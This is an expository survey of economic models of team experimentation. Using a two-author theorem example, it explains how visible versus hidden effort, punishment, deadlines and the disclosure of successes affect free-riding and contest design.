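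If the log shows that the first author worked full time for a month and found nothing, that month of work by itself lowers both authors' belief from 0.60 to 0.58. If it shows that the first author took the month off, they learn nothing from that month and their belief stays higher. The second author will therefore work harder after the first has idled than after the first has worked. This is called the discouragement effect, in which visible work without success makes teammates more pessimistic, so they work less.

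Without a log, the second author assumes that the first has worked as planned and becomes more pessimistic on schedule. Idling then does nothing to keep the second author's hopes up. As Hörner and Skrzypacz explain, shirking is more attractive when partners can see it, because they respond by working harder later than they would have if they had not noticed. (When the public news is failure instead of success, visible idling makes partners more pessimistic, and the comparison reverses.)

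### Effort when everyone can see it

To find out how much this matters, assume for now that each member's effort depends only on the shared belief *p*. Let V be a member's expected payoff from that point on, V′ the rate at which it rises with *p*, and *U* the combined effort of the other members. A member who works at *u* pays αu. The team succeeds at the rate p(u + U), which lifts the member's payoff from V to 1. As long as it does not succeed, the belief falls and V falls with it. Together these must equal the return on V at the discount rate:

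rV = −αu + p(u + U)(1 − V) − p(1 − p)(u + U)V′.

Hörner and Skrzypacz use the same method for a game in which the players do not share a prize. A member who chooses to work part time must be indifferent to working slightly more, so the terms that contain *u* have to cancel:

p(1 − V) − p(1 − p)V′ = α.

The first term is the gain from a possible success. The second is what the member loses because unsuccessful work lowers the belief, and it includes the loss from teammates working less. Once the terms in *u* cancel, the first equation reduces to rV = αU. In a symmetric equilibrium the other n − 1 members supply *U* equally, so each works at

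u = rV/((n − 1)α).

Nobody works once the belief has reached the lone-worker threshold, so V is zero at *p* = α. Solving the second equation from that point gives

V = p − α − α(1 − p) ln[p(1 − α)/((1 − p)α)].

At the authors' starting belief of 0.6, the logarithm is ln 6 = 1.79, so V = 0.4 − 0.08 × 1.79 = 0.257. Each author works at 0.1 × 0.257/0.2 = 0.128 of full time, or about 5 hours a week. With hidden effort, each would start at 0.333 of full time, or about 13 hours a week, and expect a payoff of 0.340.

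| Years without a proof | Weekly hours each, hidden effort | Weekly hours each, visible effort | Chance of a proof by then, hidden | Chance of a proof by then, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 4.0 | 0.275 | 0.122 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0.399 | 0.201 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.491 | 0.322 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.396 |

After five years, the authors with the log work longer hours than those without it, but only because they have done less work and are still more hopeful, with a belief of 0.41 instead of 0.21. At any given belief, they work less than they would without the log. If no proof ever turned up, they would eventually put in the same 1.79 person-years, so the chance of eventual success is still 0.50, but success takes much longer. Half of the successes come within 2.9 years when effort is visible, compared with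 0.87 years when it is hidden.

The whole difference comes from the authors' doubt about whether a proof exists. If they knew that one did, an unsuccessful month would not discourage them. V would then be 1 − α, or 0.8, and each author would work at 0.4 of full time, the same as with hidden effort.

The payoff of 0.257 is also what a lone author would get without discounting, because at every belief above 0.2, an author in this equilibrium is indifferent to doing more of the work. They would therefore be just as well off doing all of it themselves at once, if that were possible, with no waiting and no help from a partner. So V does not depend on the discount rate or the number of members. In a team of five, each member would work a little over an hour a week and still expect 0.257. With discounting, a lone author gets 0.244, so a partner whose effort is visible adds only 0.013, compared with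 0.096 for one whose effort is hidden.

A large prize does not remove the problem either. If each author valued a proof at $1 million, both would start full time with or without a log. But with visible effort they would ease off once their belief fell to 0.26, after 1.44 person-years of work, rather than after 4.07 with hidden effort.

### When members can react to who did the work

All this relies on the strange assumption that the authors use the log only to update their beliefs. They respond to how much work the team has done, regardless of who did it, so they never hold an idle week against anyone.

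Even without punishments, the log lets the authors take turns, as the oil companies could. They can agree that the first works full time until the belief reaches 0.43, which takes 0.70 years, and the second then works full time for the remaining 1.09 years. If the first skips a week, the second's turn starts a week later, so the first gains nothing by skipping. The second is happy to wait while the first works. Both have the same expected burden of work, and each gets a payoff of 0.357, compared with 0.340 in the symmetric equilibrium with hidden effort.

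The authors can do better still by agreeing to punish idleness. Suppose both agree to work full time until the belief falls to 0.2, and to stop for good if they see the other idling. An author who skips the first week saves at most $385 but must then finish the project alone, which lowers that author's expected payoff from about $36,700 to $24,400. The threat is credible because the partner who stops working still collects the prize if a proof appears.

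| Arrangement | Payoff to each of two | Payoff to each of five |
|---|---|---|
| Visible effort that depends only on the belief, shared equally | 0.257 | 0.257 |
| Hidden effort, shared equally | 0.340 | 0.378 |
| Visible effort, one member working at a time | 0.357 | 0.424 |
| Visible effort, all full time down to 0.2 under threat of punishment | 0.367 | 0.446 |
| Coordinated benchmark | 0.383 | 0.495 |

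A log can therefore move a team to either end of this range, depending on how the members use it. Colleagues who would never confront one another may be better off without a log.

### How much punishment can achieve

Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021), in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, study how much punishment can reduce free-riding in games like those of Bolton and Harris and of Keller and colleagues, where players see one another's trials and results but do not share a prize. Keller and colleagues had shown that free-riding leads to too little experimentation in every equilibrium in which players respond only to their shared belief. Hörner and colleagues drop that restriction and find that much of the inefficiency disappears, though how much depends on how the news arrives.

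In the best equilibria, all players use the risky option until the belief falls to some threshold, and if anyone stops early, the others stop too. This threat works perfectly if a player left alone would also stop, because one player's stopping then ends all experimentation. Each player therefore weighs the cost of one trial against the information from everyone's trials, as a coordinated group would.

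When news arrives continuously, as with a payoff that fluctuates from moment to moment, this condition always holds near the coordinated threshold. Good news at any one moment raises the belief only slightly, so the belief stays below the lone-worker threshold and the threat remains credible. Hörner and colleagues prove that the players can then get as close as they like to the coordinated benchmark if they can react to one another quickly enough.

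When news arrives only in jumps, one success can make players so optimistic that each would keep working alone, and the threat then no longer deters free-riding. The players can achieve the coordinated benchmark only if a success at the coordinated threshold raises their belief no higher than the lone-worker threshold. This is impossible if successes are at least *n* times as frequent on a good option as on a bad one. The condition is easier to meet in larger or more patient groups.

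In one of their examples, five players experiment with an option that produces successes five times as often if it is good as if it is bad. A coordinated group would stop experimenting when the believed probability that the option is good falls to 0.27, whereas a lone player would stop at 0.455. A success at 0.27 raises the belief to 0.65, so full efficiency is out of reach. Still, players in the best equilibrium continue at full intensity down to 0.399, while those in the symmetric equilibrium based only on beliefs stop at 0.450. At a belief of 0.450, players in the best equilibrium get 52.5% of what they could gain by cooperating fully, while those in the belief-based equilibrium gain nothing.

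The theorem project is at the far end of this scale, since a single proof settles the question. In such cases, the threat of punishment can get the authors to work at full speed, but only until their belief falls to the lone-worker threshold, which is 0.2 here. Suppose they have agreed to continue until it falls to 0.1 and have almost reached that point. If the last bit of work produces a proof, the project ends and both get their prize. If it doesn't, they stop as agreed. Either way, no future work is left to withhold as punishment from an author who skips the last bit, so neither author does it. The same reasoning then applies to the work just before it, and so on back to 0.2.

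Above 0.2 an author would work even if left alone, which stops the unravelling. Hörner and colleagues had to check this in detail because the threat also weakens just above the threshold, where little joint work is left to lose. They found that players must randomise there, but only over a range of beliefs that shrinks to nothing as they react faster. They also applied the result to Besanko and Wu's (2013) model of joint research, in which firms can benefit from one another's success. In the best equilibrium, firms again work at full speed down to the same threshold as in the belief-based equilibrium. This supports the figure of 0.367 for the two authors, whose shared prize gives them a similar reason to free-ride.

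These results describe the best equilibrium, which a team may not find. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory test by Hoelzemann and Klein (2020) in which subjects tended to take turns, as in Keller and colleagues' asymmetric equilibria, instead of all experimenting down to a common threshold. The sharp contrast between continuous news and jumps also depends on players reacting very quickly. Hörner and colleagues point out that if players can revise their decisions only at longer intervals, a small rise in the belief and a jump no longer differ in kind. This applies to partners who check a time log once a month.

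### When hidden work makes partners more optimistic

The two authors see no results until one of them finds a proof. Many teams instead see results, both good and bad, as they work. The founders of an online shop, for example, can watch its weekly sales, which depend on how good the idea is, how hard they have both worked, and luck.

*Uncertainty-driven cooperation* (Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya, 2020) models a team in which nobody knows the project's quality, θ, or sees anyone else's effort. Everyone sees noisy feedback, which tends to be more favorable when quality or effort is higher. The project ends at a fixed date, and the members then share an output equal to θ times their total effort. Each member's cost rises with the square of their own effort.

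When one founder secretly works a few extra evenings, sales rise. The other founder attributes some of the increase to the product, becomes more optimistic and works harder. Each founder therefore has a reason to work in addition to their own share of the output. In the theorem project, extra hidden work that fails produces nothing the other members can see, so it cannot encourage them.

The encouragement wears off because of what Cetemen and colleagues call the ratchet effect. The optimistic partner now expects the first founder to be optimistic and hard-working too. But the first founder knows that the good figures came from the extra evenings, and so is less optimistic and works less than the partner expects. Sales then disappoint, and the partner's optimism fades.

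In equilibrium, each member's effort is their current estimate of θ multiplied by a number that depends only on the date. For two identical members who split the output equally, with the other parameters set to 1, this multiplier at time *t* is

1/(1 + [(1 + t)/(1 + T)]^κ),

where *T* is the end date and κ measures how strongly the feedback responds to effort. The efficient multiplier is 1. A member who ignored the effect on the partner would use 0.5, because they receive only half of what their work produces. With *T* = 10 and κ = 1, the multiplier starts at 0.92, is 0.65 halfway through, and falls to 0.5 at the end, when there is no time left to benefit from a partner's optimism.

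If the founders could see each other's hours, they would allow for them when reading the sales figures. Extra work could no longer be mistaken for a good product, and the multiplier would be 0.5 throughout. A time log therefore reduces effort here too, but it does so by removing an incentive to work, whereas for the two authors it adds an incentive to idle.

Uncertainty about the project now helps the team, because if everyone knew θ, nobody could influence anyone's estimate of it, and the multiplier would again be 0.5. But uncertainty also leads members to put too much work into poor projects and too little into good ones, so Cetemen and colleagues find that a moderate amount is best.

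The model assumes that members learn about θ at the same speed however hard they work. This rules out the discouragement effect, which depends on unsuccessful work being more informative than idleness. The assumption seems reasonable for a shop, where the partners learn something about demand from sales even in a week when they do little work. It seems much less reasonable for a theorem, because coauthors learn nothing about it unless they try to prove it.

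A manager who sees the feedback first may want to hold some of it back. Cetemen and colleagues consider a single report, after which the members hear nothing more until the end. Later results then can't undo any optimism the members created before the report, so they have a stronger reason to create it. But they also spend most of the project with less information. In the example with *T* = 10, the best date for a single report is 2.3. Compared with continuous feedback, this report would lower expected output from 23.1 to 18.0 when κ is 1, and their formulas imply that it raises output only if κ is above about 6. Withholding feedback therefore makes sense only in projects whose interim results respond very strongly to effort.

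Visible work can also encourage partners if it brings the project closer to completion. Cetemen and colleagues contrast their model with earlier ones in which a project pays off once total contributions reach a known threshold. In those models, a contribution today makes the others more willing to contribute tomorrow because less work remains. Partners building a bridge therefore have a reason to show one another their progress, but this reason doesn't apply to two authors whose month of failed attempts at a proof has brought them no closer to finishing.

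## Setting a deadline

Bonatti and Hörner found that a deadline can reduce the harm done by hidden effort, while better monitoring may not. A deadline also does not require anyone to observe effort. Suppose a foundation promises the two authors the full value of the proof, but only if they find it by a certain date. As the date approaches, each has less reason to leave the work to the other. If they miss the date, however, they lose the chance to find the proof later.

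### Why waiting stops paying

Without a deadline, an author whose partner works full time gains by putting off a week's work, but only if the author will have a free week later to make it up. If both plan to work full time until the deadline, neither will have a free week, so a week skipped now is never made up.

The author therefore has to decide whether the week is worth working at all. A proof found this week adds less than $100,000 to the author's payoff, because the pair might have found it later anyway. Let *G* be a member's expected payoff from full-time work by everyone until the deadline, if the project is feasible. An immediate breakthrough then raises the payoff by 1 − *G*, so working full time from the start is a best reply if

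p₀(1 − G) ≥ α.

To find *G*, note that *n* members working full time on a feasible project succeed at the rate *n*, and each pays α per year until they do. The chance that they are still working after *t* years is e^(−nt). With discounting, a deadline at *T* gives

G = ∫ (n − α)e^(−(n+r)t) dt = [(n − α)/(n + r)] × (1 − e^(−(n+r)T)),

where the integral runs from 0 to *T*. A later deadline makes *G* larger, because the partner has more time to succeed, and so weakens the reason to start now.

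For the two authors, the condition becomes 0.6 × (1 − *G*) ≥ 0.2, so *G* can be at most 2/3. Since (n − α)/(n + r) is 1.8/2.1, or 0.857, the term e^(−2.1T) must be at least 0.222. The longest deadline that gets both authors to work full time from the first day is therefore ln(4.5)/2.1 = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months.

They also have reason to keep working. Their belief falls as the months pass, which makes work less attractive, but *G* falls too because less time remains, which makes work more attractive. The fall in *G* has the larger effect in this example, so the value of a week's work to the author rises from $385 in the first week, exactly its cost, to about $507 in the last. An author who wanted to work fewer weeks would skip the earliest ones, because the partner might make the later ones unnecessary, but even the earliest weeks are worth working.

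### When the deadline is further away

If the deadline is a year away, full-time work from the start is no longer an equilibrium. The authors start at about 13 hours a week, as they would without a deadline, because that is still the pace at which each is indifferent between working now and later. After 4.4 months, so little time remains that p(1 − G) equals α if both work full time to the end. They then work 40 hours a week for the last 7.6 months.

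Campbell and colleagues found the same two phases in a project that is certain to be feasible and whose successes are public. Their partners work at a low rate until a critical amount of time remains, and at the maximum rate from then on. (If partners can conceal a success, a nearby deadline also gives them a reason to keep quiet about it.)

A longer deadline shortens the burst of work at the end. By the time the burst begins, the authors have become more pessimistic, so each is willing to work full time only if the other has little time left to succeed. If the deadline is five years away, they work full time for only the last two weeks.

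| Deadline | Months part time | Months full time | Chance of a proof by the deadline | Belief at the deadline | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 6.0 | 0.379 | 0.36 | 0.295 |
| 8.6 months | 0 | 8.6 | 0.457 | 0.26 | 0.345 |
| 1 year | 4.4 | 7.6 | 0.467 | 0.25 | 0.343 |
| 2 years | 19.6 | 4.4 | 0.487 | 0.22 | 0.341 |
| 5 years | 59.5 | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.20 | 0.340 |
| None | no end | 0 | 0.500 eventually | approaches 0.20 | 0.340 |

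The best deadline for the authors is the longest one that keeps them working full time throughout. A six-month deadline would be worse than none, because it would cut off too much useful work.

### What the authors gain and give up

With the 8.6-month deadline, the authors have a 0.457 chance of finding a proof by that date, compared with 0.218 without the deadline. At their usual pace, they would take about three years to reach 0.457. But they can't continue after the deadline, so they miss about one in twelve of the proofs they would eventually have found.

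These effects nearly cancel for the authors, whose payoff rises only from 0.340 to 0.345, or about $450 each. They would get 0.367 if they worked full time until their belief fell to 0.2, but that would take 0.90 years, and with a deadline that far off they would start part time.

The gain is small because, if a proof exists, each author can expect about $66,700 with or without the deadline. In both situations an author at the start is just indifferent about doing a little more work, so by the condition for working, p₀(1 − G) equals α and the payoff from a provable theorem must be 2/3 of the prize. The proof tends to come sooner under the deadline, but this benefit is offset because the authors do more of the work early and may run out of time.

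The deadline benefits the authors only if no proof exists, because each then wastes effort worth $13,800 after discounting, instead of $15,000. If they were certain from the start that a proof existed, the best deadline would be 1.29 years away and wouldn't raise their payoff, which would be 0.8 with or without it. A reader waiting to use the theorem would still want them to have a deadline, since it would raise their chance of a proof by then from 64% to 92%.

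A team of five gains even less from a deadline. Each member has more teammates who might succeed instead, so only a very short deadline gets everyone to work full time from the start. The longest deadline that does so is just under three months away. It raises the payoff from 0.378 to 0.381, still far below the coordinated benchmark of 0.495. The team has a 0.42 chance of succeeding by then, compared with a 0.50 chance of eventually succeeding without a deadline.

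The main reason to set a deadline is therefore that it benefits people outside the team, at least when effort has a constant cost and the project may be infeasible. A foundation that wants results quickly, for example, benefits much more from the deadline than the team does.

### Keeping to the date

If the authors have no proof after 8.6 months, they still think there is a 26% chance that the theorem is provable. Another week's work would cost either author $385 and bring that author $507 on average. Both would like the foundation to extend the deadline. They could then go back to working about five hours a week each, which would be worth about $4,000 to each of them.

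If the authors expect an extension, however, they work part time from the start, as if there were no deadline. If an author skips the first week, the project can now still be finished after the deadline, so that week's work is worth only $323 to the author instead of $385. This is less than the work costs.

A deadline that they only promise each other will not work, because both will want to break the promise when the date arrives. Either someone else must be willing to refuse a late proof, or the opportunity must end, as when an oil lease expires. The foundation might also find it hard to refuse a late proof if it still wants the theorem proved.

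*Deadlines in Product Development* (Zhang, 2015) studies the same temptation to delay in a firm with a single employee, who has no teammate to free-ride on. The employee may still delay in the hope of a larger bonus later. The firm cannot see whether the employee works, and they have at most two periods to develop a product that may not be viable.

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the product is viable, a period's work on a viable product succeeds half the time, and work costs the employee $20,000 per period. If the firm ends the project after one period, a bonus of $66,667 for success is just enough to motivate the employee, who has a 30% chance of earning it. If the project continues after a failure, an employee who worked now believes there is only a 43% chance that the product is viable, so the firm must offer $93,333 in the second period. But an employee who idled through the first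 period still believes the chance is 60%. By working in the second period, that employee can expect $28,000 in bonuses, $8,000 more than the work costs. To prevent idling, the firm must therefore raise the first-period bonus to $93,333 as well.

Allowing a second period thus raises the expected bonuses from $20,000 to $42,000 and the chance of success by 15 percentage points. The firm does better with a one-period deadline if success is worth less than about $147,000 to it. Once the first period has passed, though, it would profit from continuing if success is worth more than $93,333. For values in between, the firm gains by announcing a deadline that it will later want to extend. Moroni finds that an employer with a team likewise stops the project inefficiently early, to save on the extra pay needed to prevent procrastination and free-riding.

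Zhang assumes that the firm can commit to a deadline and describes how firms do so in practice. Many companies divide product development into stages separated by "gates", at which they cancel projects that have fallen short. LEGO publishes calendar dates for its gates in company guidelines, and the guidelines take a lot of work to revise. Firms also make commitments to outsiders and other departments. When Adobe was preparing Creative Suite 3, the developer of one late component heard that the component would be dropped from the launch.

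It is less clear how often firms keep to such dates. Zhang asked 105 professionals with product development experience how often their companies enforced hard deadlines, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and the average answer was 3.6. Respondents also tended to agree that some products were still worth continuing when the deadline came, with an average of 3.8 out of 5. These answers are consistent with deadlines that end worthwhile work, but they don't establish why the firms set them. Zhang also cites a survey of 8,000 software projects in which more than 80% missed their deadlines, so work evidently often continues past the announced date.

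In Zhang's model, hard deadlines are more useful when the employee is patient or success is worth less to the firm. Patience and a small prize also make procrastination worse in the theorem project. Weinschenk (2016) argues in *Procrastination in teams and contract design* that a team does not benefit from deadlines if it can choose the best contracts and adjust its effort frequently.

Another way to prevent waiting is to make stopping irreversible. Hörner and Skrzypacz point out that this can restore the coordinated outcome among players who share only information, such as the oil companies. A company that has stopped exploring for good cannot use what its neighbours discover, so it gains nothing by stopping to wait for their results. The rule would not help the two authors, because an author who has stopped for good still gets the full prize if the other finds a proof.

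### Projects with visible progress

A deadline can help much more when a project advances step by step. In Georgiadis (2014), *Projects and Team Dynamics*, members can see the project's progress but not each other's contributions. They must put in effort immediately but are rewarded only on completion, so they work harder as completion gets closer, whereas the two authors ease off as failed attempts accumulate.

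When a project is far from completion, members of a larger team work harder, individually and in total, than members of a smaller team, because more people can finish it sooner. Close to completion, free-riding matters more, and members of the larger team work less than those of the smaller one.

*Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods* (Georgiadis, 2017) adds a deadline to a version of the model in which the total amount of work is known and progress is predictable. Suppose two partners are building a bridge that takes 4 units of work and is worth 5 to each of them. An effort of *a* costs a²/2, and they discount the future at 10% a year. The paper's formulas give the following results.

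| | Years to completion | Effort of each, first day | Effort of each, last day | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated plan | 2.2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3.20 |
| Equilibrium without a deadline | 3.9 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 2.96 |
| Equilibrium with a deadline at 2.2 years | 2.2 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 3.20 |

With the right deadline, the partners recover almost all of their loss of 0.24, while the authors recover only about a tenth of theirs. The partners know how much work the bridge needs, so they can set the deadline for when it should be finished, and no worthwhile work remains after that. The authors can't set such a date because they never know whether one more month would have been enough.

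The bridge builders still work slightly too hard early on and slightly too little later. Each puts in extra effort at the beginning because visible progress on the bridge encourages the other. If they cannot see their progress until the deadline, this incentive disappears and their efforts match the coordinated plan exactly.

The commitment problem remains, because partners who miss the deadline with the bridge nearly finished would want to postpone the deadline. Georgiadis suggests choosing the dates on which they check progress instead. The bridge pays nothing until a check confirms that it is complete. If they schedule one check at 2.2 years and the next much later, a partner who slacks before the first check delays everyone's reward until the second. In the example, a partner does not gain by slacking if the second check comes after about four years. If it came at three years, a partner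 would gain by leaving some of the work until after the first check and sharing it with the other.

This makes the first check a self-enforcing deadline, but only if the partners keep to the schedule. If the bridge needs another week's work at the first check, they will want to look again a week later rather than wait almost two years. They therefore have to commit not to meet between scheduled checks, which may be no easier than committing to a deadline.

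### Rising costs and the last-minute rush

People often work hardest just before a deadline. Blaming the two authors for not starting earlier would be justified, because a coordinated pair would work full time from the first day.

Külpmann shows that this diagnosis can be wrong when cost rises with the square of effort. In his model, effort always rises in the period just before the deadline, even if the members follow the plan that is best for the whole team. He calls this a last-minute rush.

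The simplest case is a project that is certain to be feasible and succeeds at a rate equal to total effort. Suppose two members have two years to finish it, an effort of *a* costs a², a success is worth 1 to each, and they do not discount the future. In equilibrium, each member's effort rises from 0.20 at the start to 0.50 at the deadline. In the best coordinated plan, it rises even more sharply, from 0.33 to 1.00.

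The reason is again that an early breakthrough adds less than the full prize, because members who do not succeed at the start can expect to succeed later. They can also keep the total cost of effort down by spreading the work thinly over the two years. A hard week at the beginning therefore gains them little for the effort. As time runs out, they have fewer chances left, so it becomes worth working harder. Effort at the very end depends only on the success rate and the cost of effort, so each member of a team of ten would also finish at 0.50.

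When the project may be infeasible, lack of success instead lowers effort. In some of Külpmann's examples, where the project has a 5% chance of being impossible, members ease off at first as they grow more pessimistic, then speed up as the deadline approaches. In the model with a constant cost per hour, effort declines similarly under a distant deadline, but then jumps to full time rather than rising gradually. Külpmann attributes the last-minute rush to rising costs.

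*Procrastination and Projects* (Külpmann, 2015), an earlier version of the work, called the rush before the deadline procrastination and compared it to *Torschlusspanik*, the German word for the panic people feel when a gate is about to close. The later version no longer calls the rush procrastination, and it advises managers that punishing late effort may be a mistake when a project's requirements are uncertain. A manager cannot tell from the rush alone whether team members were waiting for one another. Knowing whether they had worked less in the early months than they would have agreed to as a group would be more informative.

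## Deciding who hears of a success and how it is rewarded

Besides choosing a deadline, whoever sets up a project may be able to decide who learns of a success, how soon, and how much each member earns from it. The two authors had no such choices, because a proof appeared in their shared folder at once and was worth the same to both.

### Partners who can keep quiet

Campbell and colleagues found that partners with a well-chosen deadline are better off if they can hide their successes from each other. In their model, two partners search for successes, each of which makes a joint venture more valuable. Neither can see the other's effort or results, and either can end the search at any time by launching the venture. The first success is worth more than the second, and a partner who has had a success stops working because another would not be worth the effort. Both know that the venture is feasible,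 so each is unsure only about whether the other has already succeeded.

Suppose the partners are entrepreneurs looking for investors. A partner who searches full-time takes ten weeks on average to find one, and the search costs that partner $1,300 a week. The first investor is worth $20,000 to each partner and the second another $6,000. Every week before the launch costs each partner $200.

When the deadline is far away, each partner searches for about six hours a week, by the paper's formulas, and announces an investor immediately. They search slowly for the same reason as the two authors. Keeping quiet about an investor would lose money, because a week's delay costs $200 and six hours of searching gives a partner only a 1.5% chance, worth $92, of finding a second investor.

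In the last 15 weeks, the partners work harder and don't disclose whether they have found an investor. A partner who still has no investor puts in the equivalent of 6.9 full-time weeks by the deadline, which gives an even chance of finding one. For a partner who already has an investor, that chance is worth $3,000, the same as the cost of 15 weeks' delay. The partner without an investor suspects that the other may be hiding one but keeps searching, because the other may not have one either.

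If the deadline is between 6.9 and 15 weeks away, the partners do no more work than they would with a 6.9-week deadline. They only spread it out, and each extra week costs each partner $200. Campbell and colleagues compare this to Parkinson's law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available.

| Deadline | Payoff to each if successes are public | Payoff to each if successes are private |
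|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $4,121 | $4,034 |
| 4.1 weeks | $7,000 | $6,682 |
| 6.9 weeks | $7,000 | $8,614 |
| 10 weeks | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| 15 weeks or more | $7,000 | $7,000 |

If successes are public, the venture launches as soon as either partner finds an investor, so neither partner cares which of them found the investor. If successes are private, a partner who finds an investor can stop working and still hope to gain from the other's search, which makes finding one more attractive. But the other partner may secretly have an investor already, in which case a second adds only $6,000, which makes finding one less attractive. Campbell and colleagues show that the first effect is stronger. In the example, both partners work full time for up to 6.9 weeks if successes are private, compared with 4.1 weeks if they are public.

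With a deadline of 4.1 weeks or less, the partners would work full time even without secrecy. Secrecy then only delays the launch and leads them to search for a second investor who is not worth the cost of finding. A week's search brings the pair $1,200 in total and costs $1,300, before counting the delay. If a second investor were worth more, secrecy could be better even with a short deadline.

Secrecy also causes needless delay when both partners have found investors. Campbell and colleagues suggest a moderator who takes confidential reports from each partner and launches the venture once both have succeeded. If only the moderator can launch it, neither partner can leave the search to the other, and both work full time even without a deadline. Each would then get $10,000 in the example. But the moderator must care only about the venture, because one who also cared about the partners' search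 costs would launch after the first report, and the partners would therefore not report.

A bonus for finding an investor may not help. It makes the partners search harder, but the harder they search, the more reason a successful partner has to delay announcing it. A reward that shrinks every week encourages both effort and openness. If a partner loses as much of the reward by delaying a week as a week's work is worth in effort, both work full time and announce a success at once, provided that the first success is worth at least twice the effort of finding it.

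The same reasoning applies to committee members who each look for evidence before a decision, but not to the two authors, who have only one proof to find.

### News that arrives late

News of a success may also reach the other members late even though nobody is hiding it. *Observation delays in teams and effort cycles* (Gordon, Marlats and Ménager, 2021) studies partners who know at once when they have succeeded but hear of each other's successes only after a fixed delay. One success completes the project. In equilibrium, the partners alternate between working as hard as they can and not working at all.

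Klein and colleagues explain that partners rest to find out whether someone else has already finished. If the two authors knew that a proof existed and heard of each other's results a month late, then after one had worked full-time for a month, there would be an 8% chance that this author had found a proof and the other had not yet heard. By resting, the other avoids work that may be unnecessary. Once both have rested for long enough, they would have heard of any earlier success, so they have less reason to wait.

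Faster communication makes the rests shorter and more frequent, but it does not always make the project faster. Gordon and colleagues find that a small delay in news of a success raises the average effort of patient partners, who then finish sooner on average than if they heard of every success immediately. Patient partners have the most to gain from a delay because they work most slowly when news is immediate. Members of a larger team are better off, though according to an earlier summary by Ménager, they make less effort on average.

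The complete stops probably depend on the cost of effort being proportional to effort. In the related race that Klein and colleagues study, investment still rises and falls if costs are convex, but it no longer stops completely. Gordon and colleagues also assume that the project is feasible, so their result does not show that a delay would help two authors who doubt that a proof exists.

### Holding back news of progress

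News of someone else's progress can encourage people who doubt that a project is feasible to continue, but it can also show them that they are losing. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, look for the best time to release such news in a contest between two rivals. The contest has two stages, and the first may be impossible. Anyone who completes the first stage knows that the second can be done, though the second usually takes longer. The sponsor sees who has completed the first stage, but the rivals do not see each other's progress.

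Suppose two rivals each start with a belief of 0.6 that the first stage is feasible and, if it is, each needs a year of full-time work on average to complete it. With a public leaderboard, their belief falls to 0.17 after a year of full-time work in which neither completes the stage. Without one, a rival who hasn't completed it after a year knows only about their own failure and has a belief of 0.36. The leaderboard therefore makes them give up sooner when neither succeeds. But without it, one rival may give up even though the other has just shown that the first stage is feasible.

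Bimpikis and colleagues compare the two designs at the same expected cost in prizes, with a final prize large enough to keep the contestant who is behind from quitting. A single grand prize with no news along the way makes it more likely that somebody eventually completes the project. With the leaderboard, a project that succeeds takes less time.

They also propose a compromise they call a silent period, in which the sponsor announces nothing about the first stage until a fixed date, around the time when a rival without progress would give up. If the silence in the example lasted a year, a rival without progress would expect a 22% chance of hearing that the other had completed the first stage. On hearing this, the rival would know the project was feasible and continue. Without that news, belief in feasibility would fall to 0.17, as it would have with the leaderboard, but only after both had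 worked through the year.

With suitable prizes, the silent period is always better for the sponsor than the leaderboard. It is also better than the grand prize if the second stage is very slow and the first is sufficiently unlikely to be feasible. The sponsor pays an intermediate prize for the first stage, which the contestants split equally if both complete it in time. The Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the company's film recommendations, also had intermediate prizes, the first for a 1% improvement. Bimpikis and colleagues point out that when such a prize is announced, the other contestants learn that progress is possible.

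The final prize has to be large for this to work, because the rival who is behind has to complete both stages. If the second stage takes two years on average, work costs $20,000 a year and the discount rate is 10%, a prize of $40,000 is enough to keep the leader working, but the rival who is behind needs $84,000. With a smaller prize, that rival would leave the contest after hearing good news about feasibility.

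### One winner or a shared prize

In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015) ask how a sponsor who needs only one success should divide a fixed prize among those who succeed, and whether the sponsor should announce a success before the contest ends. The contestants want only the prize and do not benefit from anyone else's success, so they have no reason to free-ride as partners in a joint project do.

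The obvious design is to announce the first success and give the winner the whole prize. Suppose a foundation offers two rival mathematicians $100,000 for the theorem, and they have the same costs and chances as the two authors. Each works full time down to the lone-worker threshold of 0.2, which is *c*/(λ*w*), where *c* is the cost of a year's work, λ the success rate and *w* the prize. The probability that one of them succeeds is 0.50, and adding contestants would not change it.

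Halac and colleagues found that the foundation can do better by changing two rules together. It says nothing about successes until the end, then divides the prize equally among everyone who has found a proof.

| Contest for a prize of $100,000 | Person-years before everyone gives up | Chance of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Two contestants, winner takes all, success announced | 1.79 | 0.500 |
| Two contestants, winner takes all, success hidden | 1.47 | 0.463 |
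| Two contestants, equal shares, success hidden | 2.43 | 0.547 |
| Five contestants, equal shares, success hidden | 2.83 | 0.565 |

To see why this works, suppose a contestant has worked for 0.90 years without success, which is when both would give up in the public contest. There is a 78% chance that the rival has failed too. In that case the contestant should put the chance that a proof exists at 0.2, and another year's work at the current rate would bring in $20,000, just enough to cover its cost. There is a 22% chance that the rival has found a proof, in which case one certainly exists and half the prize is still available, so work brings in $50,000 a year. The average over the two cases is about $26,700 a year, which is more than the work costs, so the contestant carries on.

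Hiding successes without sharing the prize discourages a contestant, because the rival may already have won and left nothing to work for. Sharing the prize while announcing successes doesn't help either. It makes the first success less valuable and can keep the other contestant working after a proof has been found, when the foundation no longer needs the work.

With two contestants, the hidden, shared contest is better exactly when λ*w*/2 is greater than *c*. In other words, a contestant who knew that the rival had succeeded would still find it worthwhile to work for half the prize. With *N* contestants, this condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient. It is enough that λ*w*/*N* is at least *c*, so that someone would keep working even if all the others had succeeded. Between these cases, the best design may be to begin with a public contest for a single winner and switch to a hidden,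 shared one if nobody has won by a certain date. (This is the best of the designs in which the sponsor reveals either everything or nothing at any given time.)

The advantage comes entirely from doubt about whether a proof exists. If everyone knew that one did, the others would learn nothing useful from a hidden success, and the foundation could do no better than a public contest with one winner.

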